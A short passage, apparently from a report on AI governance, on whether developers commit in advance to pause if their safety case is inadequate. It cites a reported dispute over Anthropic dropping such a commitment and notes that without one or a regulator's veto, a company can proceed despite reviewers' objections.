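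A developer can also decide in advance what it will do if its case is inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment or a regulator's veto, the company can go ahead even when its reviewers find the case inadequate.
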